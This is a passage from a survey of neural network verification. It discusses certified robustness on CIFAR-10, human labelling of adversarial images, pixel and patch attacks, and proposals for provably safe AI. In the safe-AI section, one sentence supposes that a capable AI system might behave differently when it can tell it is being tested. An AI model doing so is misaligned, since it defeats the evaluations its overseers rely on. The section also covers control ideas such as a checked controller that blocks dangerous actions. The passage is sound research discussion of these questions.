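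The original checker was a C++ program, which could itself contain bugs or make rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including Farkas' lemma (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). An earlier version replaced floating point with numbers of unlimited precision, which made checking slower (*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2023).

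Zhou and colleagues object that proof production is tied to one verifier and cannot test most others. α,β-CROWN, which produced many of the recent CIFAR-10 certificates, is one of those it cannot test. Even a checked proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so the deployed program may still behave differently.

To discourage false proofs, the competition takes away 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it gives for a correct one. A tool that simply guessed "robust" would still gain points if it were right more than 15 times out of 16. One 2025 entrant, SobolBox, tests sampled inputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its description calls this verdict "high-confidence but unsound". That year's main track also included SoundnessBench, whose planted counterexamples can expose a false proof even if no other tool finds them.

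## What does a certificate for a CIFAR-10 image leave open?

A certificate covers one photograph, one network and one set of allowed changes. It does not carry over to a retrained network or a larger set of changes. People who use a classifier usually also want to know whether the label on a new photograph is right, and whether it would stay the same under changes outside that set.

### New photographs

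The competition's CNN-7 has 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, measured on 10,000 test images. On new photographs collected in the same way, its certified accuracy is probably between 65% and 67%, because the standard error is about half a percentage point. That range does not account for any bias from tuning on the test images. For photographs from another source, the estimate may be far off. The smoothed ResNet-110 mentioned earlier lost more than a third of its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, although the creators of that set tried to follow the original collection method.

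A verifier can also check a new photograph, but Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate then shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy leaves out stable mistakes only because the test images come with correct labels, which a new photograph lacks.

On the CIFAR-10 network in Toby Murray's study of rounding, more than a fifth of the labels certified under exact arithmetic were wrong.

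### Can a change of 8/255 alter what the picture shows?

The definition of robustness assumes that every image within the budget still belongs to the original class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked this using a WideResNet they had trained, which leads the RobustBench ranking at 8/255. Its attack accuracy is 73.71%, so it mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled these altered images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals.

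On average, the four people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. If they had labelled the remaining 7,371 images perfectly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. That rule made 727 images invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The others no longer showed any class clearly.

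The attack explains only part of the shortfall from 100%, about six of the nine and a half percentage points by a rough calculation. The same people mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, which are harder than average because they are images the network failed on. But AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might change the apparent class of more images.

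Three people from the research team are a small sample, and the other evidence is even weaker. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, made the same mistakes as a network on two attacked images. Still, it seems clear that 8/255 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 images show. The problem should be much smaller at the usual verification budget of 2/255, but the human test did not cover it.

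### The predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far adversarial training could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

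The study's fitted curve, converted to accuracy, levels off near 90% even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The best model in the study used a little over 10^21 operations.

The forecast therefore extends a fitted curve across almost nine orders of magnitude, and from imperfect synthetic images to perfect ones. The agreement between the plateau and the human score of 90.46% is thus less impressive than it looks, especially because the human score assumes perfect answers on nearly three quarters of the images. The fit is more reliable near the data. It showed that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images, and a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder then beat that record by about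 one percentage point.

Since 2024, the best accuracy under attack in the standard test has risen by only 1.3 points, to 74.97%. The network that achieved it is a vision transformer, a type that the study did not include in its fit. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed dropping invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their model's score to 79.49%. But AutoAttack produces different images for each network, so a list of invalid images made with one network may not suit another.

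### Networks that ignore a real change

A network can be too stable. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied small changes that give an image a new true class while the network keeps the old label. Let $O(x)$ be the label that people give to image $x$, or $\bot$ if they recognise no class. For an image of class $y$, the smallest change that produces a different class has size

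$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

If a certificate at $x$ covers a budget larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, it proves that the network misclassifies at least one image in the allowed set.

Tramèr and colleagues showed this on MNIST with a network that had a proven accuracy of at least 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, they searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same budget. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered digits.

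| Altered digits at a budget of 0.4 | People agreed on a new class | Network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made automatically | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The network kept the original label for 96% of the automatically altered digits, in line with its certificates. The proof was sound, but the perturbation budget was too large for the task.

CIFAR-10 budgets are far smaller than 0.4, or 102/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and suspect that defences trained for 32/255 already ignore real changes. A better distance measure would solve the problem if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. But such a measure would allow perfect classification by finding the nearest labelled example, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing one is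 as hard as the classification task.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks draw the boundaries between classes where people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and 60 people chose between the two labels. The study's four classifiers matched an individual person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched it about 86% of the time.

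The near-chance result partly follows from the test's design, because the two classifiers always chose opposite labels, so the average across all four had to be about 50%. The real finding is that none of the four was clearly better than the rest. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

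### Do the classes overlap?

If a cat photograph and a dog photograph are so similar that their allowed sets overlap, no classifier can be robust at both. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* summarises theorems built on this idea, in which the lowest possible error under attack rises as the classes move closer together.

At a budget of 8/255, the allowed sets of two photographs overlap only if the photographs are within 16/255 of each other in the ℓ∞ norm. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found larger distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes: any two training images differ by at least 0.212, or 54/255, and test images are at least 56/255 from any training image of another class.

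Yang and colleagues prove that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. A photograph is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. Moving it by less than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so its own class stays nearest. But building this classifier would require every possible image of each class, and nobody has more than a sample. The result doesn't conflict with the human test, because an altered photograph of a cat can look like a dog without being close to any dog photograph in the dataset.

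Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, concluded, much more pessimistically, that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They estimated each class's distribution by placing a smooth bump around every known photograph, blurred those distributions to account for the allowed changes, and calculated how much the classes overlapped.

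This bound is almost certainly too low. Chen and colleagues' smoothed diffusion classifier has 70.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2/255. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reported 68.2% at 2/255 five years before the bound appeared, though the difference between that figure and the bound is within sampling error. The best vision transformer tested at 2/255 has 91.74% accuracy under attack, so if the bound were correct, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples for about a quarter of the test images. Formal searches run after strong attacks have found far fewer.

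The overlap probably comes from the smooth bumps, since the photographs themselves are far apart. Zhang and Sun also start from an unavoidable error of 3.1% to 5.2% on their two image benchmarks before any attack, although one CIFAR-10 classifier has an error rate of only 0.56%. They do have a point about uncertain labels. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) notes that human annotators gave uncertain labels to over a third of CIFAR-10 images in a later relabelling.

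An older bound is weaker but easier to reconcile with the evidence. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) modelled CIFAR-10 with an image generator and predicted that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by a change of at most a tenth of the image's ℓ2 length. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 29, so the change could be as large as 2.9, nearly six times the usual attack limit of 0.5. The bound therefore still allows classifiers to be robust at the limits researchers use.

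### A few altered pixels

A certificate at 2/255 gives no protection against an attacker who can turn a black pixel white. In 2017, Jiawei Su and colleagues changed the classifier's label for about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images they tried by altering a single pixel in each. Their attack kept a population of candidate pixels and colours, combined the most successful ones and needed no gradients.

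If an attacker can change only one pixel, checking every possible image is almost practical. The 1,024 positions and 16.8 million colours make about 17 billion images. Changing three pixels allows 178 million sets of positions and roughly 10^30 images, so a verifier has to rule out many at once.

The linear bounds described earlier need only a small adjustment for a three-pixel budget. CROWN subtracts the effects of only the three most influential pixels, instead of the largest possible effect of every pixel value as it does for an ℓ∞ budget. The result is still too loose on most networks, because each ReLU's bound is computed for its own worst three pixels, which may differ between ReLUs.

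*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) reduces this looseness by splitting the problem by where the changes are. One kind of split fixes the position of one altered pixel and creates a case for each possible position. Another uses larger groups of pixels, with every set of three inside at least one group, so a single bound can rule out many sets. If the bound still fails once all the positions are fixed, a mixed-integer solver decides the case.

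On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, FocusBranch proved robustness to five altered pixels for 87.2% of the candidate images on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. The best earlier tool reached 42.5% and 61.4%. The candidates exclude images with a known adversarial example.

The CIFAR-10 test was much smaller, with ten images, three altered pixels and one network of 4,852 neurons, about a fiftieth as many as a CNN-7. The network labelled nine of the images correctly, and four of those had known adversarial examples. FocusBranch certified four of the remaining five, averaging five minutes each on a machine with four powerful GPUs. Deng and colleagues explain that bounds on this network are so loose that the search relies heavily on the mixed-integer solver.

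### Rotations, patches and masks

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change almost every pixel value by far more than 8/255, yet the object is still easy to recognize. Logan Engstrom and coworkers tried rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from about 93% to under 5% at the worst combination.

Rotations are easier to search than pixel changes because they have only one adjustable number, the angle. In 2019, Mislav Balunović and colleagues developed a method that divides the range of angles into short intervals, bounds each pixel's values within each interval, and passes those bounds to an ordinary network verifier. Randomized smoothing can add noise to the angle instead of the pixels. In 2021, Linyi Li and colleagues used a version of it to certify 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees, and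 got higher figures on CIFAR-10.

A patch attack can change every pixel inside a small square, which models a sticker on a road sign. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a simple defence that classifies each narrow vertical strip of the image separately and picks the most common label. If the strips are four columns wide, a patch five columns wide can touch at most eight of the 32 strips. It can switch eight votes from the winner to a rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. With 5 × 5 patches, they certified about 57.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 83.8% clean accuracy. The defence uses no noise, so its certificates are exact.

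Each of these certificates covers only its own kind of change, and attackers can use others. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an attack that lays geometric patterns over photographs. The attack was highly effective against some networks, but six people labelled more than 93% of the images correctly at every attack strength. Such patterns are awkward to turn into a set that a verifier can search, even though they are easy to describe to a person.

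### How large are verified networks?

The networks with the strongest guarantees are small by current standards. For comparison, Google's 2023 vision transformer ViT-22B has 22 billion parameters, and Moonshot's 2025 language model Kimi K2 has about a trillion.

| Network | Parameters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 for CIFAR-10 | 17 million | Exhaustive search settles most images at 2/255 |
| LipNeXt for CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Lipschitz bound for small ℓ2 changes |
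| LipNeXt for ImageNet | 2 billion | Lipschitz bound for small ℓ2 changes |
| ViT-22B | 22 billion | No comparable guarantee |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | No comparable guarantee |

Kimi K2 has almost 60,000 times as many parameters as a CNN-7. Lipschitz networks have narrowed this gap in size, but that approach does not work with standard attention layers.

For language models, specifying what to verify may be a bigger obstacle than size. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 2/255 nearly always show the same thing, so the norm gives at least a rough definition of a harmless change. Text has no equivalent, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning. Correct outputs are also harder to specify, since a CIFAR-10 classifier has one correct answer out of ten, while a language model can give countless acceptable answers and countless harmful ones.

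### Would proofs make general AI systems safe?

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees for AI systems far more capable than image classifiers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Dalrymple's coauthors include Christian Szegedy, whose team named adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped design Reluplex.

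They argue first that testing can miss failures, just as an attacker's gradient steps can miss adversarial examples. In a highly capable system, one missed failure could be catastrophic, and the system might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

Two proponents, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, also addressed the problem of size in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful AI system that nobody trusts could write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, and people would need to trust only the proof checker and the specification. They could then verify that program, or a simple controller that blocks dangerous actions, instead of a network with a trillion parameters.

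Andrew Dickson replied to such proposals in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson's main objection is that proofs concern symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that describes it. The most worrying threats, such as engineered pathogens, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson also expects that guarantees would not carry over easily between settings without constant inspection, and that AI would not greatly improve the models until too late to help.

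The CIFAR-10 results support the concern about specifications. An ℓ∞ budget is about as simple as a specification can be, yet at 8/255 it includes images that people would put in another class. Tramèr and colleagues' argument about distance measures suggests that specifying "looks the same" perfectly would be as hard as writing a perfect classifier. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that certifying correctness would require some form of ground truth at run time, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

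Nora Ammann, another member of Dalrymple's group, answered critics in January 2025. Ammann accepts that a guarantee holds only relative to a model of the world, but argues that the model only has to be good enough for a particular use, which is much less demanding than describing the whole world. People can also inspect and criticise an explicit model, whereas the assumptions behind a set of tests often go unstated.

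Dickson's prediction that help from AI would come too late looks weaker than it did in 2024. Two people used an AI programming tool to build a successful verifier, Vibecheck, so a shortage of verification software is less of an obstacle. But Vibecheck does not provide a model of biology or a definition of harm.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which dangers anyone can specify. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex take five measured quantities, such as distance and speed, so engineers can use those quantities to define which advice is unsafe in which situations. A rule against helping anyone design a pathogen can't be written as a formula like this, because the same answer about a virus can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker.
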